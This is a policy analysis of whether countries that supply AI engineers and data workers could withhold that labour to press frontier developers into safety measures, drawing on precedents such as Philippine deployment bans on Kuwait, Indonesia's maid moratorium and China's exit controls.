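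No developer appears to publish the share of its model training done by staff in India. Akimitsu's count gives only a rough indication. It lists just 17 frontier models released in 2025 by organisations outside the United States and China, but it classifies models by the organisation's nationality, so Google's Gemini would count as American even if an engineer in Bengaluru helped to train it. The most important training teams probably work near headquarters, where developers keep their senior staff and can best protect unreleased models.

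In the AI Index's LinkedIn data, AI skills appear on Indian members' profiles at three times the global average, the highest rate of any country. This suggests that India could staff many ordinary AI projects, but it is weak evidence that a developer in San Francisco could not manage without Indian engineers. Members list their own skills, and someone who connects a chatbot to an insurance company's website can list AI as truthfully as someone who designs a new training method.

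India would risk a great deal by using its authority over the centres. If 5,000 of their 1.9 million employees worked on frontier models, an order to stop that work would affect about a quarter of 1 percent of the workforce, but every foreign company with an Indian office would have to consider whether its engineers might be next. ThePrint reports that Microsoft and Amazon have committed a combined $52.5 billion to AI infrastructure and operations in India. Amazon alone is aiming for a million jobs and $80 billion in exports. The two companies could build some of those data centres elsewhere, and many of the people who lost work would never have worked on frontier models.

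India has also long pushed for its engineers to have more access to the United States. In 2016 the government challenged higher American visa fees at the World Trade Organization because Indian technology companies wanted to send more engineers there. After years of asking for better access, it would struggle to convince anyone that it was ready to keep its engineers at home. It also has little experience of imposing conditions on AI companies. According to the AI Index, India passed one AI-related law between 2016 and 2025, while the United States passed 25.

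India could more credibly impose a narrower condition, such as requiring the local offices of frontier developers to report serious incidents. This would be a small burden on developers and would not threaten banks or chip designers. Developers would probably comply to stay in the Indian market. But India's influence would then come from its customers, and its engineers would matter mainly because they gave developers a local office that inspectors could visit.

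### China's exit controls

China has gone much further than India could easily go, although the harshest measures are known only from press reports. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. According to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, there was no formal ban, but officials feared that travellers might reveal technical information or that the US might detain them to gain an advantage in negotiations.

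The same month, The Information reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding the passports of key employees, especially in research and development. NDTV repeated the claim and linked it to government pressure on the company. The Decoder noted that nobody had confirmed whether the order came from the state or from DeepSeek's own managers, or how many of the company's roughly 130 employees it affected. If the managers acted on their own to stop staff joining a rival, this would not be an example of a government withholding researchers as national policy.

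Bloomberg's report of 26 May 2026, republished by ThePrint as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), describes state action more clearly. People familiar with the matter said that government agencies now required some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. State-owned companies had long held the passports of senior executives, but extending such controls to private firms was unusual. The authorities chose people based on their importance to the country, not just their rank. Bloomberg could not establish how many people the requirement covered.

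In September Bloomberg reported that officials had extended the travel approval requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026) noted in its summary that this was not a blanket travel ban and that it was unclear whether it applied to every restricted person's family. The Chinese industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions in May. The accounts are consistent, but they rely on unnamed sources and mostly on one news organisation.

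Two published regulations give the state wider powers, though neither contains the approval system that Bloomberg described. One, on outbound investment, took effect on 1 July 2026. As translated in Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*, its Article 13 forbids investors to transfer prohibited technology by sending technical staff abroad, arranging overseas training or giving technical guidance across borders, and requires them to get permission before transferring restricted technology in these ways. The rule covers only controlled technology, so it is not a general ban on Chinese engineers taking foreign jobs.

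The other regulation, on exit and entry, took effect on 15 September. It lets the commerce ministry and other authorities bar citizens from leaving the country for breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security. Bans on the regulation's other grounds last six months to three years, but Zhou (2026) points out in *China's new exit and entry regulation* that this one has no fixed limit. The authorities must normally give the person written reasons, but they need not if doing so might affect national security, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). Some people may therefore learn of a ban only at the airport.

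These powers apply to people who have broken a rule, whereas the reported approvals apply to people because of what they know. China's internet regulator said the new rules were aimed at illegal activity and would not affect ordinary travellers (Associated Press in ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security*, 2026). Hamamoto (2026), in *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15*, looked for cases up to 6 November and found no report of anyone stopped under the technology clause. Hamamoto sells export-control software and so would be more likely to publicise such a case than to overlook it.

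China can keep its researchers from leaving partly because they have somewhere to work at home. Chinese institutions employed 11 percent of the researchers in the 2019 NeurIPS sample and 28 percent in a similar 2022 sample. The ten who returned from the United States include Yang Zhilin, founder of Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. Researchers whom the state keeps in Beijing can still develop frontier models there. If the Kenyan government kept its researchers in Nairobi, they would have to find other work, and both they and the country would lose most of the value of their training.

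The Chinese state also has administrative tools that most supplying countries lack. Its agencies know who works on what at the leading companies, and it has controlled the travel of officials and nuclear scientists for decades. It signed the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but never ratified it, so it has no treaty obligation under Article 12, which protects the right to leave one's country. India, Kenya and the Philippines have more independent courts, and their governments would have to defend comparable travel controls before judges and voters.

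Even in China the controls may drive people away. Bloomberg notes that ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers, before the state considers them important enough to restrict. American developers would then get younger researchers instead of famous ones. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, argued that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). The controls could also discourage Chinese researchers overseas from returning, since they might not be able to leave again.

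The controls are meant to keep technology in China. Officials' concern about losing it grew after Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, for $2 billion. The Chinese government ordered Meta to undo the purchase and reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country. There is no sign that the government has offered to relax any restriction in return for outside testing, incident reporting or lower risk thresholds at American developers. Even controls that worked perfectly would not necessarily make the world safer, because the researchers would build frontier models for Alibaba or DeepSeek instead.

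India could borrow only the part of the Chinese approach that treats remote technical guidance as a technology export (Article 13). It could require foreign developers to get a licence before engineers in Bengaluru did model-training work for them, and grant licences only to developers that accepted outside testing. This would respect engineers' right to leave the country, but a developer could respond by moving the project elsewhere or offering the engineers jobs in California.

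The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, by Alexander Yen, discusses how Australia and its allies could keep talent. Yen considers Chinese-style controls unthinkable there and suggests milder measures for publicly funded training, including repayment clauses, cooling-off periods and a duty to report later employment. An Indian university could ask graduates to repay part of their tuition if they joined a developer that refused testing. But if the clause required $50,000, a developer could cover it with a signing bonus, and the university would have to go to a foreign court to pursue anyone who refused to pay.

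### American visas control the flow too

A developer that wants to bring those engineers to California needs the US government's cooperation, and the government has recently been trying to reduce the number of skilled immigrants. In September 2025 President Donald Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions. He said it would protect American workers from lower-paid foreigners, according to AP's *What to know about Trump's $100,000 fee on H-1B visas* (2026). Official guidance in October exempted people already in the country who were changing from a student visa, the route most immigrants with American doctorates take.

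The courts have blocked the fee, but the administration is still pursuing it. On 8 June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for 20 states that had challenged it (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026), and in July an appeals court refused to revive it (Chowdhury, *Trump administration loses appeal over $100,000 H-1B visa fee*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security then proposed a fee of $103,265 through the ordinary rulemaking process, with public comments open until 24 September (Bureaucracy Times, *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee*, 2026). That month Trump also renewed his original order, although it remained blocked, and added further restrictions on hiring skilled foreigners (Anderson, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, 2026).

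A frontier developer could afford the fee for a top researcher, but an outsourcing company that wanted to send 500 programmers would have to pay $50 million. The fee would therefore reduce the flow of ordinary engineers much more than the flow of people frontier research depends on. It might even keep more engineering work in India, since a company that cannot afford to move a programmer to Seattle can still employ them in Hyderabad.

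The main problem for a home government is that it would be threatening to withhold people whom the American government is already trying to keep out. Some officials in Washington would welcome an Indian ban on emigration. Developers would object, but they have been objecting to American visa policy without success. Fry and Glennon warn that the supply of researchers is vulnerable to limits on foreign students, on hiring immigrant faculty and on cooperation between universities and industry. Decisions about all three rest mainly with American governments, universities and companies.

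The number of researchers moving to the United States fell 80 percent in 2025, a larger cut than India could make alone, yet American developers kept releasing frontier models. The damage may appear later, as fewer students finish doctorates, but that would be too late for a home country that wanted a concession this year.

### When AI does the engineering

AI is also changing what kinds of people a developer needs. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing covered in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

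Research has changed more slowly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work. The estimate relies on ratings from the company's own models, so it is less certain than a count of code contributions, and "leading" work is harder to define than writing code.

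The remaining researchers could become more valuable as AI does more of the work. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI can do 26 days' worth of the work almost instantly. The other 74 days still need people, so losing a key researcher for one day delays the project by about 1.4 percent. If AI could do 90 days' worth, only 10 days would need people, and the same absence would delay the project by 10 percent. The project's speed would then depend on the people who choose the experiments and notice when a result is wrong.

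This argument assumes that AI cannot soon do the last 10 days' work and that few people can. If models learn to choose good experiments, a missing researcher will matter less each month. Models could also help less experienced researchers do what only experts can do now, making the experts easier to replace. Anthropic's estimate for research rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, so a ten-year emigration policy should not assume that human judgement will stay scarce.

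Even if top researchers become more valuable, most of the benefit will go to them and not to the countries where they were born. A developer that needs 50 exceptional people instead of 500 can spend ten times as much on each, hire immigration lawyers and open an office wherever they want to live. The researchers may gain influence because they can refuse work or resign, but their home governments won't necessarily share it, since the researchers may disagree with them about AI safety or not want to represent a country they left as young adults.

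The prospects for leverage look worse for engineers in India. The AI Index found that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 percent from its 2022 peak by September 2025, while the number of older developers kept growing. AI may not be the only cause, since technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. But the pattern fits the idea that models replace routine programming before experienced judgement, and many engineering centres in India grew by doing routine programming at a lower price.

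An AI system can become a developer's next-best source of labour. If Claude can take over a task from a team in Bengaluru, replacing the team may be cheap and quick, and the developer would not need to find another country with enough programmers. India would have more leverage where a task needs local knowledge or a senior engineer's experience with a particular system, but the developer could try to hire the few people who have it directly and sponsor their visas.

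## What happened when states set terms for workers going abroad?

Governments have often stopped maids from going abroad, and one has offered nurses, to win concessions from the countries that wanted to hire them. No government seems to have withheld AI workers to make a foreign developer safer. The Philippines has the longest record. It began organising temporary work abroad in 1974, and by 2007 about 1.7 million Filipinos were working in 181 countries, according to *Distortions in the International Migrant Labor Market* (McKenzie, Theoharides and Yang, 2014).

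### The Philippine deployment law

The Philippines' *Migrant Workers and Overseas Filipinos Act of 1995* required the state to deploy workers "only in countries where the rights of Filipino migrant workers are protected". Under a 2010 amendment, *Republic Act No. 10022*, a country qualifies if it has labour laws that cover migrants, has signed international conventions on workers' rights or has a bilateral agreement with the Philippines. It must also be taking "positive, concrete measures" to protect migrants.

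The foreign ministry certified which countries qualified to receive workers, and the Philippine Overseas Employment Administration (POEA), which issued the permits at the time, could approve departures only to those countries. Board members who voted to send workers elsewhere would lose their posts and could not hold appointed office for five years. The board could also act in the national interest to ban deployment to any country. Before leaving, each worker needed a job contract checked by a Philippine labour office, so officials knew who the employer was.

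The POEA tried to apply the amended law worldwide in 2011. It had already cleared 124 countries, and on 28 October it named 41 others that failed the test. Thirteen days later it withdrew that list and suspended for 90 days the ban on sending workers to those countries, according to the POEA's *Governing Board Resolution* (2012). NTUC Phl's *POEA recalls OFW deployment ban to 41 countries* (2011) explains that the foreign ministry had withdrawn its certifications to allow time for negotiating agreements and for the countries to comply. Senator Loren Legarda complained of a "lack of coherence" between the two agencies in a statement published by the Philippine Senate.

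In May 2012 the POEA's board cleared 31 more countries, including India, Singapore, Egypt and Sudan, after Philippine embassies sent in new or amended certificates. The embassies had probably read the criteria more generously than before. Some of the countries may have improved their protections, but the resolution mentions no reforms, and 31 governments are unlikely to have made them in six months. A regulator that had to stop all data work for any developer without adequate outside testing would be similarly tempted to call weak testing adequate.

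### Three disputes with Kuwait

The Philippines has put more sustained pressure on Kuwait, where about 268,000 Filipinos were working in 2023, according to the German broadcaster DW. It has imposed three bans on sending workers there, each after the killing of a Filipina domestic worker.

| | 2018 | 2020 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Joanna Demafelis | Jeanelyn Villavende | Jullebee Ranara |
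| Workers the Philippines held back | New workers | Domestic workers, then all workers | First-time domestic workers |
| Start of the ban | February | January | February 2023 |
| Settlement | May | February | June 2024 |
| What Kuwait agreed to | An agreement on workers' treatment | A standard contract | To issue visas again |

The first ban got results quickly. An agreement on protecting workers had been pending for two years when Demafelis's body was found in a freezer, Rappler reported. President Rodrigo Duterte imposed the ban in February 2018. In April Kuwait expelled the Philippine ambassador over embassy staff's efforts to rescue workers from abusive employers, but the two governments signed the agreement on 11 May, according to The Jordan Times' *Kuwait, Philippines sign deal to regulate domestic labour* (2018). Duterte fully lifted the ban within days, Rappler reported. The publicity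 around the killing may have put as much pressure on Kuwait as the loss of workers did.

Under the agreement, employers had to provide food, housing and health insurance, let workers keep their passports and phones, and help them open bank accounts. Kuwait agreed to bar employers with a record of abuse from hiring Filipinos and to set up a special police unit to help the embassy with rescues. During the talks it had also promised a minimum wage of 120 dinars a month and eight hours' rest a day, according to the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs.

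Kuwait gave up little by making many of these promises. Kuwaiti law already forbade employers to confiscate passports, as a Philippine senator pointed out when he welcomed the deal. The wage of 120 dinars was about $400, the minimum the Philippines had set for its maids in 2006. The police unit and 24-hour hotline were more useful, because they gave workers someone to call when an employer broke the rules.

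The Philippine government also used its power over recruiters. Its June 2018 rules, published in the Supreme Court E-Library (2018), made foreign placement agencies deposit at least $10,000 in escrow. Employers had to provide proof of income, their address and the ages of everyone in the household. The Philippines could enforce these rules by refusing to process a contract, whatever Kuwait did.

Villavende died in December 2019, 19 months after the signing. An autopsy found that her employers had raped her and beaten her to death, and Philippine officials called the killing a "clear violation" of the agreement, according to Rappler (2020). The Philippine Embassy in Kuwait (2020) records that the labour secretary set two conditions for lifting the new ban: justice in her case and a standard employment contract. Kuwait agreed to the contract, and the ban ended in February 2020. *The Philippines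 lifts deployment ban on domestic workers to Kuwait* (2020) points out that it was unclear how the contract's terms differed from those of 2018, so Kuwait may only have repeated promises it had already made.

One killing doesn't prove that the 2018 agreement failed. Workers filed some 6,000 complaints of abuse, harassment and rape with the embassy in 2017, and the agreement could have prevented many such cases without preventing all of them. Judging it fairly would require comparable figures for the years after the signing.

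The third dispute went badly for the Philippines. After Ranara's body was found in the desert in January 2023, the government stopped sending first-time domestic workers to Kuwait, a ban it expected to affect up to 47,000 applicants, according to Asia News Network's *Kuwait targets Filipino visas as Philippine government flip flops on deployment ban*. In May Kuwait stopped issuing new visas to Filipinos in any occupation, and later that month it made the suspension indefinite, according to the Oman Observer's *Kuwait suspends new visas for Philippines workers in rights row* (2023). In Manila Bulletin's *Kuwait pressuring PH to lift deployment ban* (2023), Eduardo de Vega, a Philippine foreign affairs official, summed up Kuwait's position as "well we won't take other workers then". Rappler reported that Kuwait accused the Philippines of breaking their agreement and objected to its shelters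 for workers who had fled their employers.

The visa suspension lasted 13 months, during which Filipino technicians and shop assistants also lost the chance of a job in Kuwait because of a dispute about domestic workers. In the June 2024 settlement, Kuwait agreed to issue all types of visa again, and the Philippines agreed to send domestic workers who already had experience abroad, according to the Philippine Embassy in Kuwait (2024). Since the 2023 ban had covered only first-time workers, this nearly restored the situation before Kuwait retaliated. The two governments reaffirmed the 2018 agreement and created a joint working group, but the published terms contain no new protections for workers.

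### A higher minimum wage for maids

McKenzie and colleagues provide the best measurement of what happens when a supplying country raises the wage that foreign employers must pay its workers. In December 2006 the Philippine government set a minimum of $400 a month for maids anywhere abroad, about twice the going rate in much of the Middle East. The researchers used government records of every new contract to compare hiring before and after the change. They compared 18 countries where maids had typically earned less than $400, including Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Singapore, with 21 where maids already earned more, such as Canada and Italy. They also compared maids with Filipinos in 16 other occupations in the same 18 countries.

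Maids' contracted wages rose by 27 percent in the first comparison and 46 percent in the second. New hiring fell by about 45 percent and 43 percent respectively. The paper's text gives the falls as 54.6 and 56.8 percent, but its coefficients show that those are the shares of hiring that remained. Both hiring estimates are imprecise, and even the more precise one, the 43 percent fall, could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 63 percent. The reform also abolished placement fees and required skills tests and training, so the wage may not explain the whole change.

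These figures imply that total pay on new contracts fell by roughly 17 to 31 percent. Maids who still found jobs earned more, but many others found no work. Some aspiring maids had expected this and rallied in Manila before the reform took effect, saying they would work for less than $400.

McKenzie and colleagues argue that employers did not see Filipinos as interchangeable with other workers, or they would have stopped hiring them. The Philippines therefore had some power to set their wages. But its recruiters described a buyer's market in which workers from Bangladesh, India, Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Pakistan were taking jobs from Filipinos. The contract records cover only Filipinos, so they cannot show how many of the lost jobs went to women from those countries and how many households did without a maid.

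On these estimates, each 1 percent rise in pay reduced hiring by about 1.5 to 2.5 percent. If buyers of data work responded in the same way, a country whose wage floor tripled pay from $2 to $6 an hour, as in the earlier example, would lose between 81 and 94 percent of the work. This calculation applies the estimates to a much larger wage rise than those they came from. The loss could also be larger, because a developer, which usually never meets its raters, may replace them more readily than a family that cares a great deal about who looks after its children would replace a carer.

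India also sets minimum pay for work abroad. An employer in the Gulf must offer a minimum referral wage before Indian officials clear a worker with little schooling to emigrate. In September 2020, after the pandemic had cost many migrants their jobs, the government cut these minimums by 30 to 50 percent to keep Indians employable. It restored them in July 2021, after campaigners challenged the cut in court. Unlike for the Philippines, there seems to be no estimate of the effect on hiring. But the cut shows that a government may give up its terms when jobs are scarce.

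### Indonesia stops sending maids to Saudi Arabia

In June 2011 Indonesia announced a moratorium on sending maids to Saudi Arabia, after the Saudi authorities executed Ruyati binti Sapubi, an Indonesian maid accused of killing her employer's wife after repeated abuse. The Saudi government responded by suspending work permits for Indonesian maids. *Intended versus unintended consequences of migration restriction policies* (Makovec, Purnamasari and colleagues, 2018) reports that documented departures of Indonesian women to Saudi Arabia fell from 203,625 in 2010 to 110,641 in 2011 and 18,356 in 2012. That is a fall of 91 percent in two years, but the Indonesian ban can't be credited with all of it because the Saudi suspension was also in force.

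The Jakarta Post (2015) describes recruiters rushing to place workers during a three-month adjustment period, but the annual figures show little sign of such a rush to Saudi Arabia. Indonesia began enforcing the ban in August 2011, and slightly fewer workers left that year than would have left in seven months at the 2010 rate. The figures leave out women who travelled without papers, and Makovec and colleagues cite a World Bank report that undocumented migration may have increased in some cases.

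Few of the women seem to have found work in other countries. Departures to Singapore, Taiwan and Hong Kong rose gradually but made up for only part of the fall, partly because employers there wanted workers with more schooling. The departure figures don't show whom Saudi households hired instead, so the harm to those households is unknown.

Makovec and colleagues measured the effects at home by comparing districts where most female migrants had gone to Saudi Arabia in 2005 with the rest of Indonesia. Unemployment did not rise in the affected districts, but more people worked in farming and informal jobs. Household consumption did not detectably change. More children enrolled in junior secondary school, perhaps because their mothers were at home.

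This result is less reassuring for a government considering an embargo than it looks, because female migrants made up only about 0.4 percent of the population in the affected districts. Their families could have lost a great deal without changing a district's average. An earlier version of the study, *Intended vs. unintended consequences of migration restriction policies* (2016), compared villages, also covered the ban on Malaysia, and found harm to economic activity and household welfare. Families may also need foreign work most after a flood or an earthquake, a problem that *Confined to Stay* (2022) examines.

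Indonesia's ban on sending maids to Malaysia, imposed in June 2009, ended in December 2011 when the two governments signed a protocol on migrants' living and working conditions. But its restrictions on the Middle East grew, and in 2015 Indonesia extended its ban to 21 countries across the Middle East, North and East Africa, and Pakistan. By then it was protecting its citizens by keeping them at home, and gaining little influence over how Saudi employers treated the maids who still worked for them.

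### Nurses for vaccines

The closest precedent for trading workers for an unrelated concession is an offer the Philippines made in February 2021, when it was limiting the departure of health workers to 5,000 a year during the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice Visperas, a director at the labour ministry, said the government would let thousands of them take jobs in Britain and Germany if the two countries donated vaccines, according to Interaksyon's *Philippines offers nurses in exchange for vaccines from Britain, Germany* (2021).

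The Philippines offered Britain and Germany nurses in exchange for coronavirus vaccines. Britain's health ministry was not interested. It wanted to use its doses at home first and said it would share any surplus internationally later (South China Morning Post, *Philippines offers nurses in exchange for coronavirus vaccines from UK, Germany*). No deal with Germany is known. In Manila, Senator Franklin Drilon opposed the offer, saying health workers "are not commodities" (Philippine Senate, *Drilon hits DOLE's 'nurses for vaccines' policy*, 2021).

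Britain wanted foreign nurses, but in early 2021 it wanted vaccines more. It could also hope to recruit nurses from other countries, none of which was asking for vaccines in return. This was a single refusal of an offer that a ministry official made through the press, so it is weak evidence about such trades in general. Still, a developer might well reason as Britain did if a country offered it raters in return for delaying a model.

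### Why some buyers agreed

Kuwait in 2018 and Malaysia in 2011 are the clearest cases of a ban that ended with new terms. Both countries employed many maids from the country that imposed the ban, and both governments could make rules for employers. The demands concerned the maids' treatment, so the two countries could meet them without giving up anything they valued highly.

Kenya made a similar demand of Kuwait, with much less success. It stopped sending domestic workers there nearly a decade ago, but in June 2026 the two governments were still discussing a framework to protect them, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Kuwait had little need to hurry, because that month it approved the recruitment of domestic workers from ten other countries, including the Philippines, India, Ethiopia and Nepal, according to Soomro's *Kuwait approves recruitment of domestic workers from 10 countries*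 (2026). Kenya was also letting its citizens take other jobs in Kuwait, which it called an important and growing destination.

A large workforce doesn't guarantee success, however. Saudi Arabia had about 1.5 million Indonesian residents, but it answered Indonesia's 2011 moratorium with a suspension of its own. With so few disputes, it is hard to tell how much each condition matters. But the Philippines' record with Kuwait suggests that a host country's willingness to agree can fade. When the Philippines made the same demand in 2018 and 2023, Kuwait reached an agreement within three months the first time and imposed a visa ban the second.

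### Applying this to AI workers

Philippine deployment law doesn't cover most data workers. It defines an overseas worker as someone paid for work in a country "of which he or she is not a citizen", and a Filipina who rates AI answers in Cagayan de Oro is working in her own country. She needs no visa or exit permit, and no labour office checks her contract. The Philippine Congress could pass a new law for such work, and *Republic Act No. 10022* offers a partial model. It lets Filipinos go to companies with international operations only if those companies meet the POEA's contract standards. Officials could enforce that rule at the airport, but a rule for data work would need something like the vendor licence described earlier.

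A developer would be a better partner than Kuwait in one respect. The Kuwaiti government made promises on behalf of many thousands of households, and nobody could monitor what happened inside each one. A developer that agreed to outside testing would be making a promise only for itself, and wouldn't need a treaty or a new law to do so.

Unlike a developer, the US government can cancel visas. If it treated a ban on data work as an attack on American companies, it could extend the dispute to other workers, as Kuwait did. The Philippines sends nurses and teachers to the United States, and American companies employ many Filipinos in call centres in the Philippines. The Philippine government would have to decide whether outside testing of AI models was worth risking those jobs.

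A ban on rating work over a testing dispute would also have trouble keeping public support. The bans on Kuwait followed the killings of women whose names Filipinos knew, and maids who lost the chance to work there could at least expect safer jobs if the ban succeeded. Even protective rules are unpopular with people who badly want the work, as the rallies against the $400 minimum showed. In a 2010 Gallup poll cited by McKenzie and colleagues, 51 percent of Filipino adults, or about 26 million people, said they would like to work abroad temporarily, over ten times the number who did. A rater who lost her income over a testing dispute would bear that loss herself, while the benefit of a safer model would be shared with the whole world, including workers in the countries that took over her job.

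A safety condition that also protected the workers would fit the precedents better. Raters sometimes see dangerous answers before anyone outside the company does, but many have signed secrecy agreements. The Philippines could refuse to approve data-work contracts that stop a rater from reporting such answers to a regulator. This form of incident reporting would cost a developer far less than a delayed release.

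## Would data workers and supplying countries act together for safer AI?

Data workers could stop work over a safety issue without waiting for their governments. But to put pressure on a developer, so many of them would have to stop at the same time that it could not get its ratings from anyone else. The way developers buy data work makes that hard to arrange.

### Why strikes are difficult

A factory strike hurts the owner because the machines stand idle until the staff come back. If some data workers went on strike, a platform that pays by the task could offer their tasks to others within minutes, and many people are usually waiting for work. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the survey of 160 American data workers, found that 66 percent spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks. Only 30 percent said they were paid for time when no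 tasks were available.

The platform can also close a striker's account. Remotasks closed the accounts of all its Kenyan users when it left the country. Joan Kinyua, the founding president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, says in *Human Capital* (2026), an AI Now Institute interview, that she wants an end to arbitrary account closures.

Secrecy makes it harder for data workers to recruit others to a strike. Raters at five vendors may be working on the same model without knowing it, and a rater who tells the others about the project may break a non-disclosure agreement. Workers who don't know the client also can't tell whether a strike would affect the developer they object to.

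High unemployment makes trained replacements easy to find. Kinyua describes young Kenyans as well educated, fluent in English and without jobs. The journalist Jason Koebler writes in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) that nearly everyone he spoke to on a visit to Nairobi had done data labelling or content moderation, or knew someone who had. The supply of experienced workers grew in 2026, when Meta ended its contract with Sama and more than 1,000 people lost their jobs, according to WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026).

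### Unions and associations

Organising is easier when workers share an office. The African Content Moderators Union grew out of conditions at Sama's premises in Nairobi, according to a documentary for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers study their own workplaces. In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok or ChatGPT voted to form the union, seeking better pay and mental-health care. The vote drew wide press coverage, but no vendor or developer is known to have signed a collective agreement with the union.

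The Data Labelers Association also accepts people who work alone on platforms. It had 1,100 members in June 2026, according to WageIndicator, and had trained around 30,000 workers in six months. Even if every member had stopped work, the number stopping would have been less than 4 percent of the number recently trained. The association's clearest result so far is that CloudFactory, a vendor, now offers contracts of three and six months on new projects, a modest change that WageIndicator links to the publicity the association has generated.

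Content moderators have also organised internationally. UNI Global Union, a federation of service workers' unions, launched an alliance in Nairobi in April 2025 with unions from countries including Kenya, Ghana, the Philippines and Poland. The alliance demands living wages, realistic quotas, limits on exposure to traumatic material and lasting mental-health support. No developer is known to have agreed to these terms. Many of the alliance's members review social media posts, so a stoppage might disrupt Facebook more than frontier model training.

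In the United States, raters have joined the Alphabet Workers Union, which belongs to the Communications Workers of America (CWA). The number of raters among its members does not appear to be public. Raters working under Google's contract with Appen won a raise in 2023, the year before Google ended the contract. In 2025 GlobalLogic, another Google contractor, laid off more than 200 raters, some of whom had been organising.

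Kenya's ride-hailing drivers have had more success, as SOMO's *Kenya: the human cost of Big Tech's power* recounts. They went on strike in 2019, and the transport regulator then proposed to cap the platforms' commission at 15 percent. Uber, which charged 25 percent, and its rival Bolt lobbied against the cap, and the final rules set it at 18 percent in 2022. Uber sued to block the rules but dropped the case soon after another strike. The victory may be incomplete, since the drivers' union has accused both companies of still charging more than 18 percent. The drivers' success also may not carry over to data workers, because Uber needs drivers in Nairobi to serve passengers there, whereas Meta was able to move content moderation from Kenya to Ghana.

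### What the workers ask for

Most of the workers' demands concern their own conditions. Koebler lists better pay, mental-health services and benefits, and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. Kinyua adds normal hours, holidays and enough money for hospital bills. None of these groups appears to have asked for outside testing of frontier models or for lower risk thresholds.

Some data workers care what the models are for. Kinyua says, "I want to know what technology I am coming up with", and asks whether it is supposed to help people. In the American survey, 74 percent of respondents were concerned about AI spreading disinformation, 54 percent about surveillance and 47 percent about its use to suppress free speech. These answers suggest that some workers would support a safety campaign, though workers who worry about disinformation may still be unwilling to lose a week's pay over it.

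Better working conditions might also make models safer. In the same survey, 87 percent said they were regularly given tasks for which they lacked adequate training, and more than half of those with time targets said the targets were often too short to do the task accurately. AWU-CWA and TechEquity argue that this leads to riskier AI systems. They did not test any models, but the argument is plausible, since a rater who is rushed may miss a dangerous answer.

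### Three countries and one developer

Governments face a similar problem to strikers, because each can profit when the others withhold their workers. Suppose three countries each supply a developer with 20 million hours of work a year at $2 an hour, and their workers could otherwise earn $1 an hour. Each country gains $20 million a year. If two of them withhold their workers, the developer might pay the third $3 an hour for all 60 million hours. The table shows the results in millions of dollars a year.

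| | Country A gains | Country B gains | Country C gains | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three supply the work | 20 | 20 | 20 | 120 |
| A and B withhold, C supplies everything | 0 | 0 | 120 | 180 |
| All three withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | Depends on other suppliers |

Country C would need about 20,000 more full-time workers, but its gain would be six times as large. The developer would pay an extra $60 million, much less than the $200 million cost of the four-week testing delay in the earlier example. If the embargo still made AI safer, C would also benefit from that, as would every country that had never joined.

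Suppose the developer would accept the safety condition if all three countries stayed in the coalition, and each country values that result at *g* million dollars a year. Work would resume at $2, so C would gain 20 + *g* million dollars a year. Over a single year, C would do better by staying only if *g* were more than 100.

Repeated dealings make cooperation easier. If C breaks ranks, A and B can give up the embargo the next year and supply the work without conditions. C then gets 120 once and 20 a year afterwards, with no safety benefit. If C values a dollar next year at a fraction δ of a dollar now, it stays when

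(20 + *g*)/(1 − δ) ≥ 120 + 20δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to *g* ≥ 100(1 − δ). With δ at 0.9, a safety benefit worth $10 million a year is enough. But the trade may not last. If there is also an even chance each year that AI takes over the work, δ in effect falls to 0.45 and the benefit has to be worth $55 million. A and B must also be able to see that C has broken ranks, which they might not if vendors hide their clients.

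Side payments could help but would be expensive. A donor could replace the three countries' lost gains for $60 million a year. But each government could make $120 million by being the only one to leave. Removing that temptation for all three could cost up to $360 million a year, minus whatever they would pay for safety themselves.

A common legal standard would make leaving the agreement slower and easier to detect, because a government would have to repeal its law or openly stop enforcing it. But the standard would not bind a fourth country outside the agreement. If that country took all 60 million hours, A, B and C would together lose $60 million a year, and the developer would still have its ratings.

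### Kenya's outsourcing bill

Kenya's government has been trying to attract this work and shows no sign of wanting to withhold it. In November 2024, two months after an appeal court ruled that content moderators could sue Meta in Kenya, the Senate majority leader, Aaron Cheruiyot, proposed a bill to change the law on outsourcing. According to SOMO, he said the industry had insisted on the bill: "this is their ask to us as a country".

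At a public meeting that December, President William Ruto told Sama that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter", and said the company had been about to move most of its operations to Uganda. He presented the change as a way to make Kenya as attractive to outsourcing companies as India or the Philippines, according to Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits* (2025). Meta has denied lobbying for the bill. But if Ruto's account is right, a vendor's threat to leave helped change government policy, which is the reverse of the leverage a supplying country would need.

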